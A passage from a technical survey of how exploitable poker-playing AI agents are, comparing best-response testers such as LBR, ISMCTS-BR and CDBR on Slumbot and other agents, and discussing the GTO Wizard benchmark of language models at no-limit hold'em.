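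| DeepStack | Fcpa on the turn and river | −383 ± 219 |
| ReBeL | Fcpa on the turn and river | −881 ± 184 |
| Neural network by Li and colleagues, without search | Not stated | −336, no interval given |

When LBR had the same options against both agents, it lost more to ReBeL than to DeepStack, by more than the margin of error. The gap between the two versions of DeepStack is within that margin.

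These results don't show that ReBeL is less exploitable, because every result in the table gives the same lower bound on exploitability, zero. A tester can even lose more to a more exploitable player. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a tester who always plays rock breaks even on average against an equilibrium player, who can't be exploited, but loses a point every round to someone who always plays paper, who is as exploitable as a player can be.

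The network in the last row plays without search and chooses an action in about four milliseconds. Li and colleagues accept that LBR's loss doesn't prove the network flawless. They say it does demonstrate that the network aims for a strategy with low exploitability, but the loss can't establish that either.

### Exploitability when an agent computes its strategy each time

The usual definition of exploitability assumes a fixed strategy that an opponent could in principle look up. A search agent computes its probabilities during play, and they may differ the next time it faces the same situation. ReBeL, for example, picks a random iteration for each search. Modicum's strategy can also depend on earlier hands, because when an opponent makes a new bet before the flop, Modicum adds the bet to its options, solves the whole round again and saves the result for later hands.

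Michal Šustr, Schmid and colleagues extended the definition to such agents in *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (2020). They consider a series of games against an opponent who may know the agent's algorithm and can adapt from one game to the next, but can't predict the agent's random choices. The algorithm is sound to within a margin $\varepsilon$ if no opponent can do better on average than they could against a fixed strategy within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium. Soundness depends on how the agent behaves over the series, so a single search may return a very exploitable strategy, as ReBeL's can, without making the agent exploitable.

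The reverse can also happen. An agent may take every decision from some equilibrium and still be very exploitable. Suppose the agent sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses left or right. The opponent, who sees neither the coin nor the choice, guesses which way the agent went and wins a point for a correct guess or loses one for a wrong guess. The agent is safe as long as it goes left half the time overall. Two of its equilibrium strategies are:

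- left on heads and right on tails
- right on heads and left on tails

Now suppose the agent solves the game again after each toss, and its solver happens to return the strategy that goes left on heads when the coin shows heads, and the one that goes left on tails when it shows tails. The agent then always goes left, and an opponent who notices wins every round. Each decision is part of an equilibrium, but the two come from different equilibria. DeepStack avoids this kind of inconsistency by carrying its own range and the opponent's values from each decision to the next.

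In a small game, researchers can measure a search agent's exploitability by running it at every decision point, recording its strategy in a table, and computing an exact best response to that strategy. Schmid did this for continual re-solving in Leduc hold'em.

If the agent's searches are random, the table has to contain averages over many runs. Brown and colleagues averaged 1,024 runs of ReBeL in Liar's Dice, a bidding game with hidden dice. ReBeL's exploitability was between 0.015 and 0.024 in three versions of the game, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for CFR run on the whole game for the same number of iterations.

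ReBeL's exploitability figures are upper bounds because they are measured on a strategy averaged over a limited number of runs, and a best response can exploit the chance variation left in that average. For example, an agent that picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability each round has an exploitability of zero. If a researcher records only three rounds and gets rock, rock and paper, the recorded strategy plays rock two thirds of the time and never plays scissors. Always playing paper would win an average of 2/3 of a point per round against that recorded strategy, but nothing on average against the agent itself.

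Nobody can fill in such a table for full no-limit hold'em, but a tester can still play against a search agent. The tester's average winnings are a valid lower bound on the agent's exploitability as long as the tester doesn't know the agent's random choices in advance. If the agent changes with experience, as Modicum does, the bound applies to the agent under the conditions of that test.

### Further training during play

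Search usually makes a weak strategy less exploitable, but it can make a good one more exploitable. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) measured both effects in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*. Their agent starts with a neural network trained through self-play. At each decision, it trains a copy of the network further on games that start from the current situation. After the game, it goes back to the original network.

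The agent can do this with or without the protection of a gadget. With a gadget, a small temporary network learns when the opponent would take a fixed payoff instead of playing on. Another network generates examples of the hidden information the opponent could have, so the agent never has to list every possibility. DeepStack and ReBeL have to list them all, which is manageable with 1,326 poker hands but not in games with far more hidden information.

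Kubíček and colleagues computed exact exploitability in Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel (a bidding game) and Battleship on a two-by-two board. In each game, they started from three networks: one barely trained, one partly trained and one fully trained. They ran the extra training at every decision point and combined the results into one strategy.

Every method tested helped when the original network was highly exploitable, and the gadget helped most. With the fully trained networks in Leduc and Goofspiel, however, the gadget version slightly increased exploitability, even when it had more time. A gadget guarantees safety only if the calculation finishes. The researchers suspect that unfinished calculations early in the game caused errors that built up later, and that random sampling added further errors.

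They also studied a form of protection that doesn't need a gadget, in which training penalises the new strategy for moving away from the original. For a whole game, they prove that the new strategy's exploitability is at most

$$\varepsilon+R\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\eta}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the original strategy's exploitability, $R$ is the largest payoff and $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty. The limit is loose. With a largest payoff of 1, an original exploitability of 0.01 and a penalty strength of 0.1, it is 0.01 + √0.4, or about 0.64. If the agent retrains for only part of the game, exploitability in the game as a whole can exceed the limit.

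In larger games, Kubíček and colleagues could compare agents only in matches. Their agent, when given extra training, won over 80% of its Battleship games against an opponent without that training. The versions without a gadget often did better in these matches than the version with one, although they lacked the gadget's protection and had reduced exploitability less in the small games. The researchers did not measure exploitability in no-limit hold'em, but their results are a reason not to assume that adding search to a strong poker strategy always makes it harder to exploit.

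### GTO Wizard AI

GTO Wizard, a company that makes poker study tools, has built an agent that combines equilibrium-finding algorithms with neural networks. According to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), the agent trained through self-play over hundreds of millions of hands. It computes its strategy during play and handles different stack sizes and games with more than two players.

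In 2022, GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands, or 194 ± 41 mbb/h, over 150,000 hands. ReBeL had beaten Slumbot by 45 mbb/h. Provost and colleagues say this makes GTO Wizard AI the strongest agent in no-limit hold'em. They point out that Slumbot's limited set of bet sizes makes it exploitable, so some of the margin may reflect Slumbot's particular faults.

GTO Wizard AI's developers write that it "plays a strategy with close to zero exploitability itself", but they support this with neither an LBR result nor an exact measurement from a smaller game. Their benchmark, in which other programs play against the agent, doesn't measure its exploitability, because none of those programs tries to compute a best response to it. The agent may well be close to equilibrium, since it uses methods that have worked in smaller games and it beat Slumbot decisively. But "close to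 zero" is the developers' judgement, and they give no figure in mbb/h that anyone could check.

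## Stronger best responses tried on Slumbot, 2020 to 2024

Local best response (LBR) looks one action ahead and assumes nobody bets again, so a strong agent can have large weaknesses that LBR never finds. Two research groups have built testers that plan further ahead, and both tried them on Slumbot. Eric Jackson gave both groups Slumbot's strategy. Slumbot looks up its actions instead of computing them during play, so the testers could query it quickly.

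### One player instead of two

A best response is easier to find than an equilibrium because only one player still has choices to make. The agent's strategy is fixed, so the tester can treat its actions as random events with fixed probabilities, like cards dealt from a shuffled deck. This leaves a single-player problem, and Timbers, Bard and colleagues point out that its optimal solution is the best response. The tester can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

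Suppose an agent bets the size of the pot on the river, and 40% of these bets are bluffs. A tester whose hand beats only the bluffs risks one pot to win two, so a call gains 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 pots on average. A learning program can find this out without knowing how often the agent bluffs, because after enough calls its average result settles near 0.2, compared with zero for folding. If the agent were learning too, it would start to bluff less and the right reply would change.

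No program can try every action in every situation of no-limit hold'em, so the tester has to generalise from the hands it has played and may end up far from the best response.

### ISMCTS-BR

Timbers, Bard and colleagues call their tester ISMCTS-BR, short for information set Monte Carlo tree search best response. It combines LBR's use of the agent's range with the tree search and neural network of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go through self-play.

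Before each decision, ISMCTS-BR simulates many ways the hand might continue:

1. It draws a hand for the agent from the agent's exact range, which it calculates by Bayes' rule.
2. It plays forward from the current situation. When the agent has to act, it looks up the agent's strategy for the hand it drew and picks an action with those probabilities.
3. When it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, it adds this to its tree, and the network estimates how much the tester will win from there.
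4. It updates the average result of each action along the way.

For its own actions in the simulation, it uses AlphaZero's rule and picks the action $a$ with the highest

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average result of action $a$ so far, and $P(a)$ is the probability the network assigns to it. $N$ counts the simulations that have passed through this situation, $N(a)$ counts those that chose $a$, and $c$ controls how much the tester explores. The second term shrinks as the tester tries an action more often, so later simulations concentrate on the actions that have done well.

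The network learns to predict the final result of each hand and the actions the search preferred. Unlike LBR, ISMCTS-BR learns how much it can win from this particular agent in the rest of the hand, so it can learn to make a bet that pays off only two rounds later.

The tester must not plan as though it could see the agent's cards. If it kept separate averages for each hand the agent might hold, it would plan to call every bluff and fold to every strong hand. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues therefore made it keep one set of averages for all the situations it can't tell apart. The tester must also draw the hidden cards from the agent's exact range. Earlier versions of this kind of search drew them with the wrong probabilities, so they don't approach a best response however long they run.

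### How much of the best response it finds

Timbers, Bard and colleagues first tested ISMCTS-BR on opponents whose exploitability they could calculate. The table shows its winnings as a share of what an exact best response wins. The second column of results is for strategies from 10 iterations of CFR+, the variant of CFR used to solve limit hold'em. They used four small maps for Scotland Yard, a board game about a hidden fugitive.

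| Game | Against a random player | Against 10 iterations of CFR+ |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 98% | not listed |
| Goofspiel, 4 to 6 cards | 95–97% | 95.7–99.9% |
| Scotland Yard, small maps | 96–99% | 94.9–99.9% |
| Limit hold'em | 90% | not listed |

These are good results, but the opponents were weak. The researchers deliberately stopped after ten iterations to leave plenty of mistakes to find. They note that percentages become unstable as exploitability approaches zero, because a small error is then a large share of the total.

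In no-limit hold'em with the fcpa menu (fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in), ISMCTS-BR won 99% of the maximum from a player who always calls. It won at least 95% from one who calls half the time and raises the other half, and at least 77% from one who always raises. None of these players ever folds or looks at their cards, so no opponent can win more than about 50 big blinds a hand from them. The percentages for the two players who raise are measured against this ceiling, so the true shares may be higher.

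ISMCTS-BR did not always do better than LBR, and its results changed between the two versions of the paper. This table shows the share of the best response that each tester found in limit hold'em.

| Opponent | ISMCTS-BR, 2020 | ISMCTS-BR, 2022 | LBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 69% | 97% | 99% |
| Plays at random | 99% | 90% | 65% |

LBR does very well against a player who always calls because its assumption about the rest of the hand is correct. ISMCTS-BR once missed almost a third of what it could have won from the same player, although the best response is simple. When a learned best response wins little from a complicated agent, the reason may be that the best response was poorly trained.

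ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 mbb/h against Slumbot with the fcpa menu, about 1.7 times what a player loses by always folding. The paper gives no margin of error.

### Continual depth-limited best response

ISMCTS-BR has to train a new network for every agent it tests. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's AI chips to play games and four more to train the network. Milec and colleagues wanted a tester that could respond to a new opponent immediately, so they developed continual depth-limited best response (CDBR), which uses the same kind of search as DeepStack but fixes the opponent's strategy within the lookahead.

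To choose each of the tester's moves, CDBR works out the agent's range and builds a lookahead. It fills in the agent's real probabilities wherever the agent acts, then runs CFR, updating only the tester's strategy. Where the lookahead stops, it uses an ordinary value function, which assumes that both players play perfectly from there on.

CDBR takes less computation than DeepStack's search. It doesn't need a gadget to protect it against other ranges, because the agent's path to the current situation is known exactly. It also doesn't have to average the strategies from all iterations, since CFR's current strategy converges against a fixed opponent.

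Milec and colleagues prove that CDBR wins at least the value of the game if its values and calculations are exact. This holds because the tester could always play its equilibrium strategy inside the lookahead, and if the agent makes mistakes after the lookahead, the tester can only do better than it assumed. Averaged over both seats, CDBR therefore at least breaks even, while LBR can lose heavily. The guarantee weakens when the values are inaccurate, and nobody has exact values for no-limit hold'em.

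A longer lookahead usually helped in small games. Against a random player in Leduc, CDBR won 74.4% of the maximum when it looked one action ahead, 96% with three and 97.1% with five. ISMCTS-BR won 98%. In six-card Goofspiel, CDBR won 90.7% when it looked one action ahead and 100% with three, while ISMCTS-BR won 97%.

CDBR won 1,774 ± 137 mbb/h from Slumbot with the fcpa menu. Milec and colleagues also ran LBR against the same version of Slumbot with the same menu, and it won 1,388 ± 150 mbb/h. CDBR won 386 mbb/h more, with a margin of error of about 200, so it was clearly the better test here.

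ISMCTS-BR's result of 1,259 lies inside LBR's confidence interval. The comparison is fair because Jackson confirmed that both groups had received the same strategy. Despite its training, ISMCTS-BR did no better against Slumbot than LBR, which uses a short rule and involves no learning.

### Why looking further ahead can win less

A longer lookahead doesn't always increase CDBR's winnings. Milec and colleagues explain why with a variant of matching pennies. The tester and the agent each pick heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and the tester wins one point if they match. If both pick tails, the agent can choose to lose 10 points instead of one. A sensible agent never does this, but the agent in the example always does, and it picks heads two thirds of the time.

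The best response is to always pick tails, which wins 1/3 × 10 = 3.33 points on average. The table shows what CDBR does with three different lookaheads.

| What the lookahead covers | What CDBR plays | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own choice | Heads half the time | 2 |
| Also the agent's heads or tails | Always heads | 0.67 |
| Also the agent's choice of payment | Always tails | 3.33 |

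With the shortest lookahead, CDBR assumes that the agent will respond perfectly to any pattern, so it plays the equilibrium strategy. It picks tails half the time and gets some of the 10-point payoffs by luck. The middle lookahead accounts for the agent's preference for heads, but still assumes a one-point payoff for tails. CDBR therefore expects 2/3 of a point from heads and 1/3 from tails, so it always picks heads, which exploits the small mistake but never reaches the large one.

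LBR's large early bets in hold'em cause a similar problem. To avoid it, a tester needs to know how the agent plays after the lookahead. Milec and colleagues note that this would require a separate value function for every opponent. ISMCTS-BR learns such a function, but has to be trained again for each opponent.

In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) propose a search that uses a small set of strategies for play beyond its lookahead and accounts for the opponent's known habits there. In experiments with poker and Battleship, it more than doubled the winnings from opponents whose mistakes came after the lookahead. They designed it to exploit weak opponents safely, but the same idea could strengthen a tester.

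### Why the Slumbot figures differ

In 2016, LBR won about 4,000 mbb/h from Slumbot, more than twice what CDBR won later. In the table, which compares the results, "rebuilt" refers to the version of Slumbot that both later groups received.

| Tester | Slumbot version | Menu | Waits until the turn | Winnings (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBR | 2016 original | Fold, call | No | 522 ± 50 |
| LBR | 2016 original | 56 bets | No | 763 ± 84 |
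| LBR | 2016 original | 56 bets | Yes | 3,763 ± 104 |
| LBR | 2016 original | Fcpa | Yes | 4,020 ± 115 |
| ISMCTS-BR | Rebuilt | Fcpa | No | 1,259, no interval given |
| LBR | Rebuilt | Fcpa | No | 1,388 ± 150 |
| CDBR | Rebuilt | Fcpa | No | 1,774 ± 137 |

Timbers, Bard and colleagues compared ISMCTS-BR's result with the 522 and 763 that LBR had won without waiting. They concluded that ISMCTS-BR outperformed LBR unless an expert told LBR when to wait. But nobody in 2016 had tested LBR with the fcpa menu and no waiting. When Milec and colleagues ran that test on the rebuilt version, ISMCTS-BR's advantage disappeared.

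The later figures are most likely so much lower than 4,020 because Slumbot itself was different. With the same fcpa menu and the same rule about waiting, LBR won far less than it had in 2016. Waiting no longer helped LBR against the rebuilt version, so it doesn't explain the difference.

Timbers, Bard and colleagues describe their Slumbot as a "best effort" reproduction. Jackson supplied data files from 2016, but the researchers ran them with newer code and a new configuration that he believed was the closest match. He later confirmed to Milec and colleagues that the strategy differed from the one LBR had been tested against. Nobody has explained which change removed the weakness that LBR had exploited on the turn and river.

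The original Slumbot is therefore exploitable for at least about 4,000 mbb/h, and the rebuilt version for at least about 1,800. Because these are lower bounds, either version could be the more exploitable one.

All three tests of the rebuilt version used only fcpa, so the testers had little chance to profit from translation.

Researchers could calculate exactly how much an opponent can win from Slumbot with this menu. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues put the fcpa game at 4.42 × 10^13 decision points, about a seventh as many as limit hold'em. The exact method that Johanson and colleagues used for limit in 2011 should handle a game of that size, since Slumbot's strategy is already stored. Lisý and Bowling did this kind of calculation, with smaller stacks, for their bot without card abstraction. An exact figure for Slumbot would also show how far each of the three testers fell short of the best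 response.

### The learned best response in OpenHoldem

In *OpenHoldem*, Li and colleagues propose another tester, DRL-BR. It uses deep reinforcement learning to train a network against a fixed agent, then measures how much the trained network wins, using AIVAT to remove some of the luck.

DRL-BR learns from the results of the hands it plays and doesn't need to know the agent's probabilities, so it could test a private program over the internet if the owner allowed enough hands. But it has much less information than LBR, ISMCTS-BR and CDBR, which all calculate the agent's exact range. DRL-BR has to learn from noisy results which hands the agent's bets represent.

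Li and colleagues describe the method but report no winnings for it. Their exploitability results come from LBR, which lost to both agents they tested. Against their reconstruction of DeepStack, the result depended heavily on LBR's options:

| LBR's options | Chooses from the first round | Waits until the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | −429 mbb/h | −27 mbb/h |
| Fcpa | −155 mbb/h | −708 mbb/h |

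They take these losses to show that the agent is very difficult to exploit. But waiting improved LBR's result with one menu and made it much worse with the other, which suggests that the differences reflect LBR's own mistakes more than the agent's.

In one of their matches, a program made of hand-written rules won 57 mbb/h over 100,000 hands from the version on Slumbot's website, which gives a positive lower bound on Slumbot's exploitability. CDBR won about 30 times as much from the rebuilt version by consulting that version's strategy.

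### What it would cost to test a search agent

A search agent has to compute every answer it gives a tester. Each search covers all of the agent's possible hands, so the tester needs only one search per betting situation. The table gives rough computing times, assuming the agent takes five seconds per decision, the upper limit for DeepStack, and makes three decisions in an average hand.

| Test | Searches by the agent | Time on one graphics card |
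|---|---|---|
| Ordinary match, 100,000 hands | 3 per hand | 17 days |
| LBR with fcpa, 100,000 hands | up to 9 per hand | 52 days |
| CDBR with fcpa, 100,000 hands | up to 30 per hand | 174 days |
| LBR with 56 bets, 100,000 hands | up to 171 per hand | 2.7 years |
| ISMCTS-BR with fcpa, training | at least 205 million in total | at least 32 years |
| Exact best response limited to fcpa | about 3 billion in total | about 500 years |

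The LBR figures use Lisý and Bowling's multiplier of $n+1$ for $n$ bet sizes.

For CDBR, the table assumes that the lookahead covers one betting round. If each player has put in one big blind before the flop, the fcpa menu allows 20 decision points in the flop betting, and CDBR needs the agent's strategy at the 10 where the agent acts. The turn and river each have at most 10 such points, and the agent's strategy for the first round can be reused in every hand.

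ISMCTS-BR trained for 100,000 steps on 2,048 examples each, or about 205 million examples. The table counts one search per example, but ISMCTS-BR also queries the agent during its simulations. AlphaZero's usual setting is 800 simulations per move, so the actual number of searches could be hundreds of times higher.

Computing the exact best response means covering about 4.1 million sets of public cards, after merging equivalent flops, and around 800 river betting situations for each set under the betting menu.

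On this estimate, CDBR is feasible. A hundred graphics cards could finish the test in two days, and AIVAT could reduce the number of hands needed. An agent that gives different probabilities each time, such as ReBeL, would take longer to test, because estimating a probability to within 0.1 can take about 100 runs, or eight minutes for a single situation at five seconds a run. Networks that play without search, such as the one Li and colleagues built, would take much less computation to test.

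### Using a learned copy of the agent

Timbers, Bard and colleagues suggest training a network to imitate an agent that is too slow to query. The tester can plan against the faster copy and then play the real hands against the agent itself, so the lower bound stays valid.

ISMCTS-BR used a similar approximation in Go. AlphaZero normally runs 800 simulations before each move, but ISMCTS-BR predicted those moves with AlphaZero's network alone, without the search. By the end of training, it won roughly 20% of its games against one version of AlphaZero and 40% against another. Training it in stages, starting against an AlphaZero that ran one simulation per move and working up to 800, raised its win rate to around 90%. The rough copy of AlphaZero was good enough to find serious weaknesses in a very strong program, although the first attempt missed most of them.

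Errors in the copy would matter more in poker because the tester also uses the copy to infer the agent's range. Suppose the agent always bets with a pair of aces and bets 2% of the time with a certain weak hand, but the copy bets the weak hand 4% of the time. After two such bets, the tester would overestimate the likelihood of the weak hand relative to the aces by a factor of four.

The copy can also wrongly predict how the agent will respond. If the copy folds to a pot-sized bluff 60% of the time, bluffing appears to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 pots. If the real agent folds only 45% of the time, the bluff loses 0.1 pots. The copy is likely to be least accurate in unusual situations, for which it has few examples. A search agent's value network is also most likely to be wrong in those situations, so a tester that relied on the copy could miss the agent's mistakes there.

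*PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a search agent for competitive Pokémon battles, another game with hidden information, and tests it with a version of LBR that uses the agent's own calculations. Each test took 256 games, with about two minutes of search per game. One version of the agent was competitive against fixed opponents, but LBR exploited it in every mode of play. The tester chooses its replies using the agent's estimates of what each outcome is worth, so it can't plan around errors in those estimates. A similar tester would be poorly suited to finding mistakes in DeepStack's value networks.

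Nobody appears to have published a test of a search agent in full no-limit hold'em that used ISMCTS-BR, CDBR or any other tester stronger than LBR. Recent work on learning to exploit poker opponents still relies on small games for exact measurements. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), for example, uses Leduc poker and the even smaller Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck.

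## Why win rates say little about exploitability, with evidence up to 2026

Most published evidence about strong no-limit agents consists of match results, which measure an agent's average winnings against one opponent or a small group. Exploitability depends on the opponent that would do best against the agent, and the agent may never have faced that opponent.

Leaving luck aside, an agent that loses a match by 100 mbb/h has an exploitability of at least 100 mbb/h. A win gives no lower bound above zero.

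### A mistake that opponents rarely reach

Suppose a bot makes a mistake that costs it three big blinds on average, in a situation that human players reach once in 1,000 hands. Against humans, the mistake costs three thousandths of a big blind per hand (3 mbb/h). Over 120,000 hands, the length of Libratus's match, it would come up about 120 times and cost 360 big blinds, far less than that match's margin of error of about 9,600 big blinds.

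If results have a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, measuring a win rate to within 3 mbb/h takes about 72 million hands. AIVAT, a method for reducing the effect of luck, would lower this to about 7 million. Even then, the result would show only a slightly lower win rate, not where the loss came from.

Now suppose an opponent knows about the mistake and can bring the situation about in every fourth hand, 250 times as often as before. The bot plays the same way, but the opponent now gains 3,000 / 4 = 750 mbb/h, as much as anyone can win from a player who always folds.

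An opponent may have to make a bad call to reach the situation where the bot is weak. If that call loses one big blind on average, the opponent gains two big blinds each time instead of three, and their win rate falls to 500 mbb/h. The weakness also stays hidden partly because good players avoid the bad call unless they know about the weakness it leads to. Local best response (LBR) did best against most of the 2016 bots when it called every bet before the turn, which no sensible player would do.

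### Act1 and Slumbot

Slumbot beat Act1 in their match at the 2016 competition. But LBR's best result was 4,020 mbb/h against Slumbot and 3,302 against Act1, so Act1 was less exploitable by this measure. Lisý and Bowling conclude that bots' results against LBR and against each other may not predict one another.

LBR may have missed a worse weakness in Act1, but the exact figures for limit hold'em confirm that the two rankings can differ.

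The sizes of the win rates are more informative than how they rank the bots. Every match among the top three bots of 2016 ended with a margin below 24 mbb/h, but LBR won at least 130 times that figure from both Slumbot and Act1, which could not have been predicted from the match results.

*PokaiTrainer* reports a similar contrast in competitive Pokémon. Two versions of an agent, which solved for their strategies with different methods, both won 51.7% over 2,048 games against fixed opponents. A version of LBR that knew the agent's strategy played 256 games against each, and its win rates against the two differed by 34 percentage points.

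### How much a professional's failure is worth

Human professionals are a better test than another bot with a fixed strategy, because they look for weaknesses and change their play when they find one. The four specialists who played Libratus had 20 days to look and shared $200,000, most of it divided according to their results. Provost and colleagues note that such matches are hard to arrange, because organisers have to match what top professionals could earn at high stakes and the play has to continue for weeks. If players this strong can't find a way to win, that is some evidence that no easy way exists. The 2009 bot with hard translation lost 13,500 mbb/h to a program that ignored its own cards, and professionals would probably have noticed a weakness that crude within days.

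How much their failure should change our view depends on how likely they were to succeed. Suppose that before the match, we think a program is as likely as not to have a large weakness. If professionals would find such a weakness half the time, their failure lowers its probability to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times1}=\frac13$$

If they would find it only one time in twenty, the probability falls from 50% to about 49%.

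Human opponents probably had little chance of finding the kind of weaknesses LBR exposes. Each of the four specialists who faced Libratus played 30,000 hands, so a situation that arises once in 1,000 hands would have come up about 30 times. From 30 observations, a player can estimate how often the program folds to within about 18 percentage points. If all four pooled their observations, the margin would be about 9 points. They still wouldn't know which hands the program folds, because folded cards aren't shown, whereas LBR looks up the exact folding probability for every hand. DeepStack's opponents had less data, since none of them played more than 3,000 hands.

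The Claudico match gives a rough idea of how much of a bot's exploitability professionals miss. Four professionals beat Claudico by about 92 mbb/h. Like the competition bots that lost more than 3,000 mbb/h to LBR, Claudico relied on card abstraction and translation. Nobody tested Claudico with LBR, and it may have been harder to exploit than those bots because it solved the river during play. But even if its exploitability was only 1,000 mbb/h, the professionals won less than a tenth of what a best response would have won.

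Limit hold'em also provides evidence that win rates are a poor guide to exploitability. Polaris narrowly beat professionals in 2008, although a best response would have won more than 220 mbb/h against any one of its strategies.

Winning matches against humans is evidence that a program has no crude weaknesses that an opponent could find by trial and error, but it is little evidence that the program has no weaknesses that take its full strategy to find. If somebody only wants to know whether a program will beat professionals, the win rate is the right measure and exploitability matters much less.

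### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

In March 2026, the company GTO Wizard opened its poker agent to outside programs through a public interface. Provost and colleagues used this benchmark to test large language models. Each model played 5,000 hands with the competition's usual blinds and stacks, and AIVAT removed much of the luck. The models received a written description of the hand so far, without calculators or other tools, and replied with an action and their reasons for it. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting took 636 hours to play its hands and cost $1,915.

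The table shows selected results, converted to mbb/h. The last five rows, apart from GPT-4, are simple players that the researchers added for comparison.

| Player | Winnings against GTO Wizard AI (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −160 ± 30 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −178 ± 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −301 ± 75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −414 ± 125 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 ± 151 |
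| Always folds | −646 ± 33 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 |
| Always calls | −2,411 ± 262 |
| Plays at random | −2,849 ± 300 |
| Always goes all-in | −3,806 ± 43 |

OpenAI's models improved from −1,362 to −160 in two years and nine months. Every model lost, and each loss is a lower bound on that model's exploitability, subject to the margin of error.

A win rate against a player is only a lower bound on that player's exploitability, and results against simple players show how far below the true figure it can be. A player that always folds has an exploitability of exactly 750 mbb/h, but GTO Wizard AI won only 646 mbb/h against it. It probably missed the other 104 by folding some weak hands as dealer, which gives up the small blind to a player that would have folded. Kubíček and colleagues note that GTO Wizard AI folds many unsuited hands in that position.

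An agent that always calls has an exploitability of about 50,000 mbb/h, but GTO Wizard AI won 2,411 mbb/h against it, less than 5% of that. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, so it presumably keeps bluffing a player who never folds. It presumably also doesn't bet all 200 big blinds whenever it is slightly ahead, which is how a best response would win the full amount.

The benchmark even ranks two of the simple players in the wrong order. The player who always goes all-in lost more than the one who always calls, but is less exploitable. An opponent of the all-in player has to decide whether to risk everything before seeing any public cards. Against the caller, the opponent could go all-in before the flop with the same hands and do at least as well, and can do even better by waiting until all the public cards are dealt.

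### Mistakes that an equilibrium player doesn't punish

Provost and colleagues distinguish two types of mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that an equilibrium strategy would never take and that loses money even to a perfect opponent who doesn't adapt. A frequency mistake is an action that belongs in the equilibrium strategy but is taken too often or too rarely. Only an opponent who adapts to the pattern can profit from a frequency mistake.

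The simplified betting game used earlier to explain purification shows the difference between win rate and exploitability. At equilibrium, the first player bets half the pot with every winning hand and a third of the losing ones, and the second player calls two thirds of the time. Betting and checking a losing hand then both earn nothing on average, so the first player earns the same amount however often they bluff. The table shows the first player's average winnings, as a share of the pot, with four strategies.

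| First player's strategy | Against the equilibrium opponent | Against an opponent who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Never bluffs | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Bluffs with every losing hand | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Never bets | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Never bluffing and always bluffing are frequency mistakes. The equilibrium opponent wins nothing extra from a player who makes either one, but an opponent who adapts gains a sixth of the pot by always folding to the player who never bluffs and always calling the player who always bluffs. Never betting is an expected-value mistake, because the player's winning hands never get called. All three players are equally exploitable, but a match against the equilibrium opponent would reveal only the one who never bets.

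Provost and colleagues state that their benchmark measures only expected-value mistakes, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt. They suggest adding an adaptive opponent so that the benchmark could also measure exploitability.

Language models make both types of mistake. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its own hands, mostly by confusing suited and unsuited cards, and this error affected the rest of the hand. It also re-raised from the big blind only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so an opponent could infer from a re-raise that its hand was strong. The models seemed to look for the best action with the cards they held, without considering which other hands they would play the same way. They also varied their actions much less than GTO Wizard AI.

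For these reasons, Provost and colleagues call the models "likely highly exploitable". That seems right, but they didn't measure it, and a test with LBR would be expensive. At GPT-5.4's price of about $0.38 a hand, asking the model about each of the 1,326 possible two-card holdings would cost around $500 for every hand played. Repeating the questions to estimate probabilities would cost more.

*PokaiTrainer* measures how exploitable predictable play can be, though again in Pokémon. When the agent always played its most probable action, a best response gained an average of 0.117 per decision, on a scale where the result of a game runs from −1 to 1. When the agent instead picked actions at random according to its calculated probabilities, the gain was 0.0004. Both figures come from the agent's own simplified model of the game, so they don't account for any mistakes in that model.

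### PokerSkill and the rankings since

In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) improved the language models' scores by giving them a library of advice written by experienced players. At each decision, an ordinary program classifies the hand, the public cards and the betting, and retrieves the relevant advice. It also gives each type of hand a budget for betting and another for calling. Larger bets use up more of the budget, so a player with a middling pair might be able to call one or two bets before the program recommends folding. The language model chooses from the actions that remain.

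The table shows winnings against GTO Wizard AI in mbb/h, with margins of one standard error. Each PokerSkill agent played at least 5,000 hands.

| Language model | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| None (the first action the rules allow) | | −132 ± 19 |

The improvement is about 2.3 standard errors for GPT-5.5 and for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 1.2 for Claude Opus 4.7, so the improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 could be luck. The evidence for Claude Opus 4.6 may be weaker than it looks, because the original benchmark gives the model's ordinary score a margin of 86 rather than 44. The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and the two together did clearly better than either.

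Li and colleagues say that all three agents outperform Slumbot, which lost to GTO Wizard AI by 194 ± 41 mbb/h in 2022. They acknowledge that the comparison is indirect, since none of the agents played Slumbot. Even if the agents would beat Slumbot, they could still be more exploitable than it is.

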